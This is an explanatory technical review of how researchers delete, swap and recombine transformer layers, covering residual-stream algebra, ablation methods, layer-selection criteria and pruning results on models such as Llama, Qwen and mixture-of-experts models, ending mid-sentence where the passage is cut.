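# Removing and recombining transformer layers: what truncated models show about how the full model works

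## Transformer layers and the ways to remove or recombine them

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Almost all of its computation takes place in a stack of layers that have the same design and differ only in their position and their weights, the numbers learned in training. Llama 2 7B, whose weights Meta lets anyone download, has 32 such layers. Anyone with the weights can run the model with a layer removed or two layers swapped and test what it still gets right.

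Researchers remove or recombine layers for two reasons. One is to save memory and time, as Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) did by dropping layers from BERT and similar early models in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*. The other is to learn how the intact model works. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones to find out what different depths of a model contribute. For the first purpose, it is enough that the pruned model works, but a claim about the full model also requires an account of exactly what the deletion changed.

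### From text to a prediction

The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each. It then keeps one vector at each token position. Each layer changes this vector only by adding to it, so at any depth the vector equals the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

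Each layer, or block, consists of two sublayers. The attention sublayer carries information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of vectors derived from them to the position's own vector. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", information about the Colosseum can reach the last position, where the model predicts the next word, only through attention. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a learned matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another learned matrix.

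Before a sublayer uses the stream, a normalization step rescales it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write out a common variant, RMSNorm, for the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that they studied at Google DeepMind. The step divides a vector $z$ by the root mean square of its $d$ entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain $G$:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(z) = \frac{z}{\sigma(z)}\,G, \qquad \sigma(z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i z_i^2}$$

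Because of the division, a sublayer receives the direction of the stream but not its length. Adding the same vector changes the direction of a short stream more than that of a long one. After the last block, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

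Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. This model predicts from the current token alone, so at best it can learn which token tends to follow another, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Every larger transformer contains the same direct path, but the path carries only part of these statistics because the layers also supply some of them. If an experimenter deletes every layer, only this path remains.

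### The residual update

Write $x_l$ for the stream on entry to block $l$, and $f_l$ for everything that the block adds, with its normalization included. Starting from the embedding $x_1$, each block performs the update

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

The $x_l$ term on the right is the residual connection. Deleting layer $l$ sets $f_l(x_l)$ to zero, so $x_{l+1} = x_l$ and the next block receives the input that the deleted block would have received.

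A plain feed-forward chain has no skip connections. Its output is $f_3(f_2(f_1(x)))$, so if $f_2$ is removed, $f_3$ receives the raw output of $f_1$, a kind of input it was not trained on. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) compared the two designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images. The plain chain was a 15-layer VGG network with the same number of channels throughout, so that any layer could be removed, and the residual network had 110 layers grouped into 54 blocks. Deleting any single layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a block of the residual network made no noticeable difference, apart from a modest loss at the blocks that lower the image resolution. The VGG network could still run with a layer missing because the remaining layers had compatible sizes, but this was not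 enough to preserve its accuracy.

Substituting the update into itself shows where the tolerance comes from. For three blocks,

$$x_4 = x_1 + f_1(x_1) + f_2\big(x_1 + f_1(x_1)\big) + f_3\Big(x_1 + f_1(x_1) + f_2\big(x_1 + f_1(x_1)\big)\Big)$$

In a residual network, every route from input to output either enters or bypasses each block, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ routes, and deleting one block closes half of them. A plain chain of layers has only one route, and deleting any layer closes it. Veit and colleagues took this difference as a first explanation of their result. It explains why a residual network need not fail when a block is deleted, but not how well the network then performs, because the routes share blocks and carry very unequal amounts of signal.

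*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), a pruning study of language models, starts from the same sum. It argues that removing one term might do little harm if the terms were numerous and independent. They are not independent, because each block computes its term from a stream that contains all the earlier terms. The study therefore predicts that deleting a shallow layer should do more damage than deleting a deep one.

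Some recent models don't fit the single-stream equation. Models with hyper-connections have several parallel residual streams, and they learn how each sublayer reads from the streams, how it writes back to them, and how the streams mix. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) reports that frontier language models have adopted such designs. Deleting a block from one of these models is ambiguous, because the experimenter has to decide whether to delete the mixing step too. *GHC* (2026) describes a simplified variant that avoids this ambiguity because the streams pass from one sublayer to the next without mixing. Much of the deletion literature is based on GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2, which have a single stream.

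### What one deletion measures

A toy model with a single number in place of the vector shows how the blocks depend on one another. The input $x_0 = 1$ is also the embedding, and three blocks add $f_1(x) = x$, $f_2(x) = 0.1x$ and $f_3(x) = x^2$ in turn. The stream goes from 1 to 2, then to 2.2, and ends at 2.2 + 4.84 = 7.04.

Without $f_2$, the third block receives 2 instead of 2.2, and the output is 2 + 4 = 6, a drop of 1.04. The missing term accounts for 0.2 of that, and the other 0.84 arises because $f_3$ adds 4 instead of 4.84. Without $f_1$, the stream goes from 1 to 1.1 and ends at 2.31, a drop of 4.73. The missing term accounts for 1 of that, and the smaller outputs of the later blocks account for the other 3.73, nearly all of it from $f_3$.

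| Deleted block | Output | Total loss | Its own missing term | Change in later blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_1$ | 2.31 | 4.73 | 1 | 3.73 |
| $f_2$ | 6 | 1.04 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| $f_3$ | 2.2 | 4.84 | 4.84 | 0 |

Deleting a layer shows only the sum of the two parts. Judged by total losses alone, $f_1$ and $f_3$ would seem about equally important, although $f_3$ itself adds 4.84 to the output and $f_1$ adds 1. McGrath and colleagues borrow two terms from causal inference to make the distinction. The total effect is the change an ablation produces when its consequences run through the whole network. The direct effect is the change it produces when every later layer's output is held at its original value. In a real transformer they also hold the final normalization factor fixed, since otherwise a change in one term would rescale all the others.

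The two parts can also cancel. In another toy model from McGrath and colleagues, the output is $y = x + f(x,u)$, where $x$ normally equals the input $u$ and $f$ adds nothing. Setting $x$ to zero makes $f$ add $u$, so removing $x$ has no total effect on the output, even though $x$ normally supplies all of it. The researchers found partial compensation of this kind, known as self-repair, in the Chinchilla model.

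### The operations as layer programs

For the alterations themselves, Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, provide a compact notation. They treat the layers of a trained model as a library of functions and write any altered stack as a list of layer indices in order of execution, $\pi = (i_1, \dots, i_K)$. If $B_l(x) = x + f_l(x)$ stands for the whole of block $l$, with its residual connection, the program computes $B_{i_K}(\dots B_{i_1}(x_1))$. They count layers from 0. Counting from 1, an intact six-layer model is the program (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6), and the main operations look like this:

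| Operation | Layer program | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete block 3 | (1, 2, 4, 5, 6) | Block 4 receives the output of block 2 |
| Delete the run 3–4 | (1, 2, 5, 6) | Block 5 receives the output of block 2 |
| Keep a prefix of three | (1, 2, 3) | The unembedding follows block 3 |
| Delete the attention of block 3 | (1, 2, 3ᴹ, 4, 5, 6) | Only the MLP of block 3 runs |
| Delete the MLP of block 3 | (1, 2, 3ᴬ, 4, 5, 6) | Only the attention of block 3 runs |
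| Swap blocks 3 and 4 | (1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6) | Each runs at the other's depth |
| Repeat the run 3–4 | (1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5, 6) | The run processes its own output |
| Join two models | (1, 2, 3 → 4′, 5′, 6′) | The primed blocks come from another model |

A truncated model is any working model left after a deletion, and a prefix model is a truncated model that keeps only the first $k$ blocks. Researchers usually insert an adapter at the join between two models, which is a small learned map from one model's stream to the other's.

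Sajjad and colleagues compared several patterns of deletion. For example, if two layers are removed from a six-layer model, dropping from the top leaves (1, 2, 3, 4) and dropping from the bottom leaves (3, 4, 5, 6). Their symmetric pattern keeps both ends, (1, 2, 5, 6), and an alternating pattern could leave (1, 2, 4, 6). All four truncated models are the same size and use the same amount of compute, but each is missing a different pair of layers.

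The effect of deleting a sublayer depends on how attention and the MLP are connected within the block, which the notation $f(x)$ does not show. In GPT-2, the MLP runs after attention and its input includes attention's output, so the block adds $f(x) = a(x) + m(x + a(x))$ to the stream. In the Pythia models, as Lad and colleagues point out, the two run in parallel, so $f(x) = a(x) + m(x)$. Removing attention from a GPT-2 block therefore also changes the input of that block's MLP, just as removing $f_2$ in the toy model changed the input of $f_3$. In Pythia, removing attention leaves the output of that block's MLP unchanged and affects only the input of later blocks.

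In the toy model, whether order matters depends on which blocks are swapped. Swapping $f_1$ and $f_2$ leaves the output at 7.04, because each multiplies the stream by a constant. Swapping $f_2$ and $f_3$ gives 6.6, a smaller drop than deleting $f_2$ causes. Running $f_2$ twice gives about 8.28.

The number of possible programs grows quickly with the number of layers. The open-weight model Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so deletion alone allows $2^{36}$ programs, about 69 billion. Li, Li and Zhou trained a small network to choose a program for each question. They limit its choices to blocks of at most four consecutive layers, each of which the model skips, runs once or runs twice, so the network cannot swap layers. Other experiments cannot be written as an ordered list of layers. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) ran the middle layers of Llama 2 in parallel on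 the same input and averaged the results.

A layer program also doesn't record whether anyone trained the model afterwards. Sajjad and colleagues trained every reduced model for three epochs (passes through the training data) on the task at hand, partly in the hope that the layers on either side of a cut would adjust to each other. This kind of repair is called healing. Sun and colleagues kept the weights frozen in their Llama 2 experiments. A healed model shows what the remaining layers can learn to do, which is weaker evidence about what they did before the cut.

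### What stands in for the missing output

Deletion belongs to a wider family of interventions, ablations, in which an experimenter overwrites a component's output and observes the effect. The replacement need not be zero. For a block that would add $f_l(x)$, the usual options are:

- zero ablation, which adds 0 and is the same thing as layer deletion
- mean ablation, which adds the average of the block's outputs over a set of texts
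- resample ablation, which adds the output that the same block produced on another text

These ablation methods are different experiments and can change the output in opposite directions. Suppose the toy model has two possible inputs, 1 and 2, on which $f_2$ adds 0.2 and 0.4 respectively. The normal output for input 1 is 7.04. Zero ablation of $f_2$ lowers it to 6, while mean ablation raises it to 7.59 and using the value from the other input raises it to 8.16.

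Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and they generally prefer to replace an activation with one from a second, carefully chosen prompt. An experimenter can run the model on "The Louvre is in", save one component's output, and insert it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". The landmark changes but the language and grammar stay the same, so if the prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component handled something specific to the landmark. Zero ablation would have removed the component's contribution to landmark, language and grammar at once.

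Mean ablation lies between deletion and resampling. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation and resampling both remove only the information that varies across the chosen texts and keep whatever is constant. This can matter a good deal for whole layers. If a block adds the same large vector to the residual stream for every text, mean ablation keeps that vector, but deletion removes it, so later blocks receive a stream without an offset that was present throughout their training.

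Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can do harm. It removes information about the input, and it may also insert something misleading, either because the replacement resembles the output for a different input or because it conflicts with the rest of the stream. They call the second effect spoofing, and to reduce it they search for the constant replacement that damages the model least. They tested this in GPT-2 small on MLP sublayers and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer), using sentences where the model has to supply the right one of two names. For the median component, the loss under the best constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. No constant contains information about the input, so the extra loss under zero and mean ablation comes from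 the choice of replacement. These percentages come from one task and from components smaller than a block, but for any task or component, zero and mean ablation do at least as much damage as the best constant, by definition.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested a related concern, that some places in a network may be fragile to any disturbance of a given size. Mean ablation adds a perturbation to a block's output, equal to the mean output minus the actual one. They added the same perturbation with its entries shuffled, which keeps its size and place but removes its relation to what the block computed. In the smallest version of MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention with another kind of sequence layer, the shuffled perturbation did almost the same damage. Averaged over blocks, the difference in accuracy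 was between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. In DeiT-Small, an image transformer that uses only attention, the real ablation was worse by up to 4.2 points, so the test can detect a block whose content matters. Both are vision models, but the method is not specific to images.

Lad and colleagues chose zero ablation over mean ablation so that every swap would have a matching deletion. The deletion matching the order 1-2-4-3-5, for example, was 1-2-4-5.

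### Measuring the damage

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each actual next token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4.

The other two common measures compare the truncated model with the full one and need no correct answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence sums over all possible next tokens, with $p$ for the full model's probabilities and $q$ for the truncated model's:

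$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Top-1 agreement is a cruder measure, the share of positions where both models rank the same token first.

The three can disagree even on a single prediction. Suppose the full model splits its probability between "Rome" and "Italy" after "The Colosseum is in", two truncated models split theirs in other proportions, and the text continues with "Rome".

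| Model | "Rome" | "Italy" | KL from full model | Same top token | Perplexity on "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | – | 1.67 |
| Truncated A | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.045 | no | 2.22 |
| Truncated B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.311 | yes | 1.11 |

Model B has a better perplexity than the full model and the same top token, but its KL divergence is about seven times model A's. B is the better result for someone who wants a useful small model, but it also shows the larger change, which matters to someone studying whether the missing layer affected the computation. Lad and colleagues report KL divergence and top-1 agreement on a million tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection. They also report the change in entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability.

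Li, Li and Zhou score whole answers instead. They call a program valid for a given question if it leads to the correct answer. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, call a program rescuing if the standard pass fails on that question and the altered pass succeeds. Validity is defined separately for each question, so a program that rescues one answer may make others wrong.

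### Three inferences

Researchers draw three main conclusions about intact models from experiments of this kind. One is that if the model works without a layer, that layer is redundant because other layers duplicate what it did. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) describes a whole line of pruning work as identifying redundancy through ablation, and Sajjad and colleagues based their alternating pattern on the hypothesis that neighbouring layers preserve similar information. But a layer can have a small effect without being duplicated. In the toy model, deleting $f_2$ reduces the output by only 15%, yet no other block duplicates it.

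If a model fails when an early layer is removed, one explanation is that the layer prepared material that later layers depend on. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that only the very first layer was crucial. Lad and colleagues found a similar sensitivity and infer that the first layer is more an extension of the embedding than a normal layer. The toy model's $f_1$ fits this reading, since most of the damage from removing it appears in later blocks. But later blocks may also fail because the stream they receive is unlike anything in their training, and the size of the failure does not distinguish this from the loss of specific material.

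The most ambitious conclusion, that a reduced stack which still performs a task is the circuit for it, may not hold. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out the behaviour in the full model. Heimersheim and Nanda give a simple case in which either of two components, A or B, is enough to produce the right output. Removing just one of them changes nothing, so neither is necessary. A stack that keeps A and lacks B performs the task without error, even though B may have been producing the output in the full model.

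## What survives when whole blocks are removed

### Deleting a single block

Lad and colleagues deleted each layer in turn, and swapped each pair of adjacent layers, in four GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers and four Pythia models with 24 or 32. The largest model has 6.9 billion parameters. Without further training, the altered models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy. That range presumably excludes the first layer, because deleting or swapping it ruined every model. Middle layers tolerated both operations well. Scores on HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), ARC-Easy (school science questions) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) showed the same pattern.

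Without a working first layer, the models made very high-entropy predictions rather than repeating one token. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but the GPT-2 models kept most of their predictions. Lad and colleagues propose a four-stage account of depth that starts from this uneven sensitivity.

For intermediate layers, swaps did less damage than deletions. The update equation shows what separates the two. If $x$ is the stream on entry to block $l$, blocks $l$ and $l+1$ together add:

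| Order | What the two blocks add |
|---|---|
| Normal | $f_l(x) + f_{l+1}(x + f_l(x))$ |
| Swapped | $f_{l+1}(x) + f_l(x + f_{l+1}(x))$ |
| Block $l$ deleted | $f_{l+1}(x)$ |

Block $l+1$ receives $x$ and computes the same output whether block $l$ is deleted or swapped with it. The swap only adds a late contribution from block $l$, computed from a slightly different input than in the full model. Lad and colleagues take the milder damage from swapping as a sign that some operations in the model commute (give the same result in either order), though they ask for more experiments. The result supports a weaker claim, that the late contribution is better than none.

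In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers from Llama 2 7B and from Baichuan2-7B, an open-weight model trained mainly on Chinese. Again the first layers mattered most, and many middle and late ones mattered little. The last layer was an exception, and deleting it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity on book excerpts from 7.60 to 13.37. They suggest that this layer's MLP works as part of the final token classifier.

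Newer models look similar. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, divided four open-weight models into groups of two adjacent layers and deleted one group at a time. They call a group critical if deleting it more than doubles perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They found 4 critical groups out of 14 in Qwen3-1.7B, 5 of 17 in Gemma-3-4B, 3 of 16 in Llama-3.1-8B and 3 of 20 in Qwen3-14B. The critical groups were usually at the start of the stack.

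*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing single layers had minimal effect for some early layers of Qwen-2.5-7B and some deeper layers of Llama-3.1-8B, while other single deletions sharply reduced performance on generated mathematics and code. Depth is a fair first guess at a layer's importance, but which layers matter most differs between models and tasks.

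### Why the damage does not add up

If deletions were independent, anyone could delete layers one at a time, record the damage and add up the numbers. Su and colleagues checked this by brute force. They evaluated every possible set of up to six deleted groups (up to four in Qwen3-14B), about 53,000 pruned models in all. Write $c(S)$ for the increase in loss when the set $S$ is missing. The interaction between two groups is

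$$\mu(\{i,j\}) = c(\{i,j\}) - c(\{i\}) - c(\{j\})$$

and it is zero if the damage simply adds.

The toy model from the previous section has a negative interaction. Deleting $f_2$ causes damage of 1.04 and deleting $f_3$ causes damage of 4.84, but deleting both causes damage of only 5.04, because most of the damage from losing $f_2$ came through $f_3$. In the real models, pairs of critical groups also had large negative interactions, but there the reason was that once a model has failed, a second deletion cannot make it much worse.

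Among the other groups the interaction was positive, so deleting two nearby groups increased the loss by more than the sum of the increases from deleting each alone. The effect faded with distance and was close to zero beyond about ten layers. It mattered more as more groups were removed. With six groups missing from Qwen3-1.7B, the average gap between the true loss increase and the sum of the individual increases was half the average loss increase. The figure was 31% for Gemma-3-4B and 25% for Llama-3.1-8B.

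A missing constant offset could explain the interaction. Su and colleagues tested this by using mean ablation instead of deletion, and the interaction remained. They conclude that it comes from the lost computation.

Deleting a single long run of layers is a bad way to shorten a model that won't be repaired afterward. When four or more groups were deleted, the best set to delete always consisted of two or three separate runs, and deleting the best single run instead gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher.

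### Choosing by similarity

Deleting 8 of 32 layers allows about 10.5 million choices, too many to test in most models, so researchers rank layers by a cheaper score. Men and colleagues use one they call Block Influence. With $x_l$ as the stream entering block $l$ and $x_{l+1}$ as the stream leaving it,

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_l \cdot x_{l+1}}{\|x_l\|\,\|x_{l+1}\|}\right]$$

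A block's score is one minus the cosine of the angle between the residual stream vectors before and after it, averaged over token positions and texts. A block that hardly turns the stream scores near zero. To choose which blocks to remove, researchers run the intact model on unlabelled text (Men and colleagues used books), record the stream at every depth, score every block, and delete as many of the lowest-scoring blocks as required.

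Block Influence tends to fall with depth because the residual stream grows longer, regardless of what each layer has learned. Suppose a block adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream. If the stream has length 2, the cosine between the block's input and output is 0.894, so the score is 0.106. If the stream has length 10, the score is 0.005. Men and colleagues show that in a randomly initialized model whose sublayers normalize their input, the stream's length grows roughly with the square root of depth while each addition stays bounded. Later blocks therefore turn the stream less, even before training. They also find high similarity between input and output in the deep layers of trained models, but because this similarity can arise without training, a low score alone is weak evidence that training left a layer idle.

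The score also ignores the stream's length. In the toy model the stream is a single positive number, so its direction never changes and every block has a Block Influence of zero, although deleting $f_3$ changes the result by 4.84. Length matters less in real models because they normalize the stream before using it, but a block that lengthens the stream still reduces the weight of everything later blocks add.

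Scoring blocks one by one misses combinations as well. Suppose the stream is (1, 0), one block adds (0, 1) and the next adds (0, −1). Each block turns the stream by 45 degrees and scores 0.29, yet together they leave it unchanged. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* avoids this by measuring the angle across a whole run of $n$ layers:

$$d(x_l, x_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x_l \cdot x_{l+n}}{\|x_l\|\,\|x_{l+n}\|}\right)$$

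The distance is 0 for vectors in the same direction and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. For a chosen $n$, the method computes this distance for every possible starting layer, averages it over sample texts, and deletes the run of $n$ layers with the smallest average.

This method can only delete one continuous run of layers, a pattern that Su and colleagues found damaging without repair. It also compares the streams only at the last token of each text because, according to the study, only that position depends on the whole sequence. But a layer may do its work at earlier positions, where later attention sublayers use the result, and the distance at the last token does not measure that work.

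A deeper limitation of both measures is that they treat all directions in the residual stream alike. A small change along the direction that separates "Rome" from "Italy" can alter the answer, while a large change in another direction may have no effect. Su and colleagues tested this on models whose cuts they had repaired with a fitted linear map. For runs of layers of equal length, the rank correlation between a similar cosine distance and the actual increase in loss was between −0.21 and 0.36. When they instead used the error left after the repair, weighted by the gradient of the loss to reflect how strongly the output responds to each direction, the correlation was between 0.53 and 0.86. On Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model that mostly uses linear attention, which takes less compute, the cosine criterion selected the first layers for deletion.

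### Choosing by perplexity

The pruning method Shortened LLaMA instead measures damage directly. It deletes each block in turn, measures the perplexity of the remaining model, and then deletes the least damaging blocks together. Because it scores each block with all the others in place, it misses interactions between blocks. The blocks that do the least damage individually tend to be neighbours, and deleting neighbours together does extra damage. When Su and colleagues chose four groups by their individual damage, perplexity was 33% above the optimum in Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it in Gemma-3-4B.

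SLEB, another pruning method, deletes one block at a time and measures all the remaining blocks again before the next deletion. That search found the exact optimum in 13 of 20 settings. In 3 of the other 7, the best set kept a group that the search had deleted early and could not put back.

Even a thorough search cannot protect an ability that the test text does not exercise. Su and colleagues scored their repaired models on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions where guessing gives 25%. The table compares three ways of choosing which layers to delete. In the last column, the search minimized the loss on a separate set of 285 MMLU questions.

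| Model | Deleted | Full model | By Block Influence | By perplexity (SLEB) | By MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7 of 28 | 63.5% | 36.1% | 24.7% | 31.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8 of 34 | 60.6% | 24.1% | 27.5% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 of 32 | 68.4% | 67.1% | 28.4% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10 of 40 | 80.8% | 68.4% | 25.9% | 75.1% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the perplexity search modeled Wikipedia text better than Block Influence did (perplexity 23.6 against 39.4). It did so by deleting middle layers that contribute little to predicting that text, but MMLU accuracy fell almost to chance. The model still put most of its probability on the four answer letters, so the drop was not merely a formatting failure. Block Influence did much better on MMLU in the two larger models because it removed deep layers. In Gemma-3-4B, its choice of layers left the model at chance, although a much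 better choice existed.

*Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a study of vision models, cites a related finding by Kim and colleagues that which layers look redundant in Llama and Qwen depends substantially on the objective used to select them. This is evidence against treating redundancy as a fixed property of a trained network.

### How much of the stack can go

Researchers first studied layer removal in BERT-type models, which Sajjad and colleagues retrained on each task after dropping layers. According to Lad and colleagues' summary of that literature, the models keep most of their performance even after aggressive pruning. Removing layers from large decoder models is a harder test, because nobody retrains them for each benchmark.

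*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* is the best-known study of this question. It covered seven open-weight models from the Llama 2 and Qwen families plus Mistral 7B and Phi-2, with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. It deleted longer and longer runs of consecutive layers from each model, chosen by angular distance, and tested the result with and without healing. Healing meant training small added matrices on 164 or 328 million tokens of C4, a large collection of web text, which is a tiny amount compared with the more than 2 trillion tokens used to pretrain Llama 2.

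MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing about 45–55% of the layers in the Llama 2 family, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Llama 2 70B could lose up to roughly half of its 80 layers before its accuracy collapsed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, behaved similarly. Healing improved these scores only modestly and moved the collapse to a slightly larger cut.

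Without healing, next-token loss on C4 jumped to the level of random guessing at about the same point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. With healing, the loss rose slowly and steadily, with no jump where question-answering failed. For Llama 2 70B, this continued until at least 80% of the layers were removed. A healed model can thus predict ordinary text tolerably well while answering exam questions no better than chance.

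Accuracy can also hold steady while perplexity gets much worse. Men and colleagues removed 9 of the 32 layers from a Llama 2 7B model with 4-bit weights, without healing. Perplexity rose from 8.03 to 40.78, but MMLU accuracy went from 43.17% to 43.35%. A flat accuracy curve therefore doesn't mean that the removed layers did nothing.

One control in the angular-distance study helps separate the effect of healing from the choice of layers. The researchers ignored similarity and deleted the deepest layers except the very last one. Accuracy fell rapidly towards guessing without healing, but nearly matched that of the similarity-based choice with it. They conclude that healing repairs the mismatch at the cut and does not supply new knowledge. This is plausible, at least for exam questions, because healing used only a small amount of generic text. But since two different cuts gave almost the same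 healed performance, the healed curves are weak evidence of which deep layers the intact model relied on.

### Two readings of the plateau

The study offers two explanations for the flat region, and both could be true. Current pretraining may make poor use of the parameters in deep layers, and shallow layers may play a critical role in storing knowledge.

Even under the first explanation, the deep layers must do something useful. Next-token loss after healing rose each time more layers were removed, and scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag fell as soon as any layers were missing. The researchers end by proposing that shallow layers hold and retrieve knowledge while deep layers do more complicated computation. On that account, the model uses its deep layers well, but for tasks other than MMLU.

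The second explanation only partly fits the newer MMLU results. When Su and colleagues used MMLU questions to guide the search, it deleted deep layers, and Llama-3.1-8B still scored 62.3% with 12 of its 32 layers gone. So this model, like Llama 2, needs surprisingly few of its deep layers to answer exam questions. But deleting middle layers reduced the score almost to chance, which suggests that the answers depend on more than the first few layers.

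The two experiments also do not show where the knowledge is stored. A middle layer may be essential because it stores a fact or because it retrieves one stored in an earlier layer. A deep layer that the model can do without may hold a copy of something that shallower layers also hold. Deletion shows that the removed weights are not necessary for the answer, which is how the study states its premise, but it does not show that they contain no knowledge.

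### Models from 2025 and 2026

Recent models show the same broad pattern, but they tolerate less plain deletion than the Llama 2 question-answering curves might suggest. Su and colleagues searched exhaustively for the least damaging deletion, which gives a useful bound. They deleted layers in adjacent pairs and selected the best set on separate text. The table shows the resulting WikiText-2 perplexity, with no repair.

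| Model | Layers | Full model | 8 layers deleted | 12 layers deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 26.5 | 73.4 | 229.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 32.0 | 46.7 | 93.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13.7 | 33.6 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 15.0 | 23.1 | not tested |

Removing eight layers multiplied perplexity by about 1.5 to 2.8, even with the best choice of layers. A better ranking of layer pairs could hardly improve the result on this measure, because the search had tried every combination.

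On MMLU, larger models again tolerated losing more layers. With about 37.5% of the layers removed and the cuts repaired, every method left Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-4B within three points of chance. Qwen3-14B still scored 53.3% when the search for layers to remove used MMLU questions. Qwen3.8-27B fell from 83.5% to 57.6% with 16 of its 64 layers removed, and to 31.2% with 24 removed. Su and colleagues did not run the MMLU-guided search on Qwen3.8-27B, so a better choice of layers may exist.

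Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many parallel MLPs, called experts, instead of one, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Deleting a layer therefore removes its attention and all its experts. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, removed layers from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, GLM-4.7-Flash and Gemma-4-26B-A4B without healing, choosing the layers by a greedy perplexity search. They then had each model write solutions to mathematics and coding problems, with hundreds or thousands of attempts per problem, and counted the problems it solved at least once.

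At a nominal cut of 50% of the layers, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B kept 9.4% of its original coverage and GLM-4.7-Flash kept 5.4%. Removing half the experts from every layer instead left coverage at about 100% in both, although that cut keeps nearly all the computation for each token. Smaller layer cuts also severely reduced performance on hard problems. With 30% of its layers removed, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 3 of 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition with 2,048 attempts per problem, while the intact model solved 29. On Minerva, where removing layers did less harm, some models with missing layers covered more problems than the original did.

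These tests all require long generated answers, so they don't show whether mixture-of-experts models have the flat MMLU region seen in Llama 2. *E³-Pruner* (2025) reports a better result for DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. The model's overall accuracy across several tasks was 78.9% with 8 layers removed and 74.3% with 16. The paper compares its method with others that include Sheared-LLaMA, which trains the model as part of pruning, so these figures are a poor guide to how accurate the model would be if layers were only deleted.

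## Why the choice of test changes what seems to survive

Llama 2 70B could lose up to about half of its layers before its MMLU accuracy collapsed, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lost most of its ability to solve AIME problems with only 30% of its layers removed. These results come from different models as well as different tests. On MMLU, a model only has to pick one of four given answers, while an AIME problem requires it to write a solution that may run to thousands of tokens.

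### Ranking answers and writing them

To score a four-option question by likelihood, an evaluator gives the model the question and marks the answer correct if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. The model doesn't write anything. Because only their order matters, all four probabilities can fall a great deal without changing the score.

Suppose an intact model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.70 and each of the other three 0.10. After a deletion, the correct letter has 0.010, the others have 0.008, 0.007 and 0.005, and the remaining 97% is spread over unrelated tokens. Likelihood scoring still marks the question correct. If the model instead sampled its answer from these probabilities, it would start with one of the four letters only 3% of the time.

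A multiple-choice test also gives credit for guessing. If the full model scores $a$, the truncated model scores $a'$, and guessing gives $c$, the share of above-chance performance that survives is

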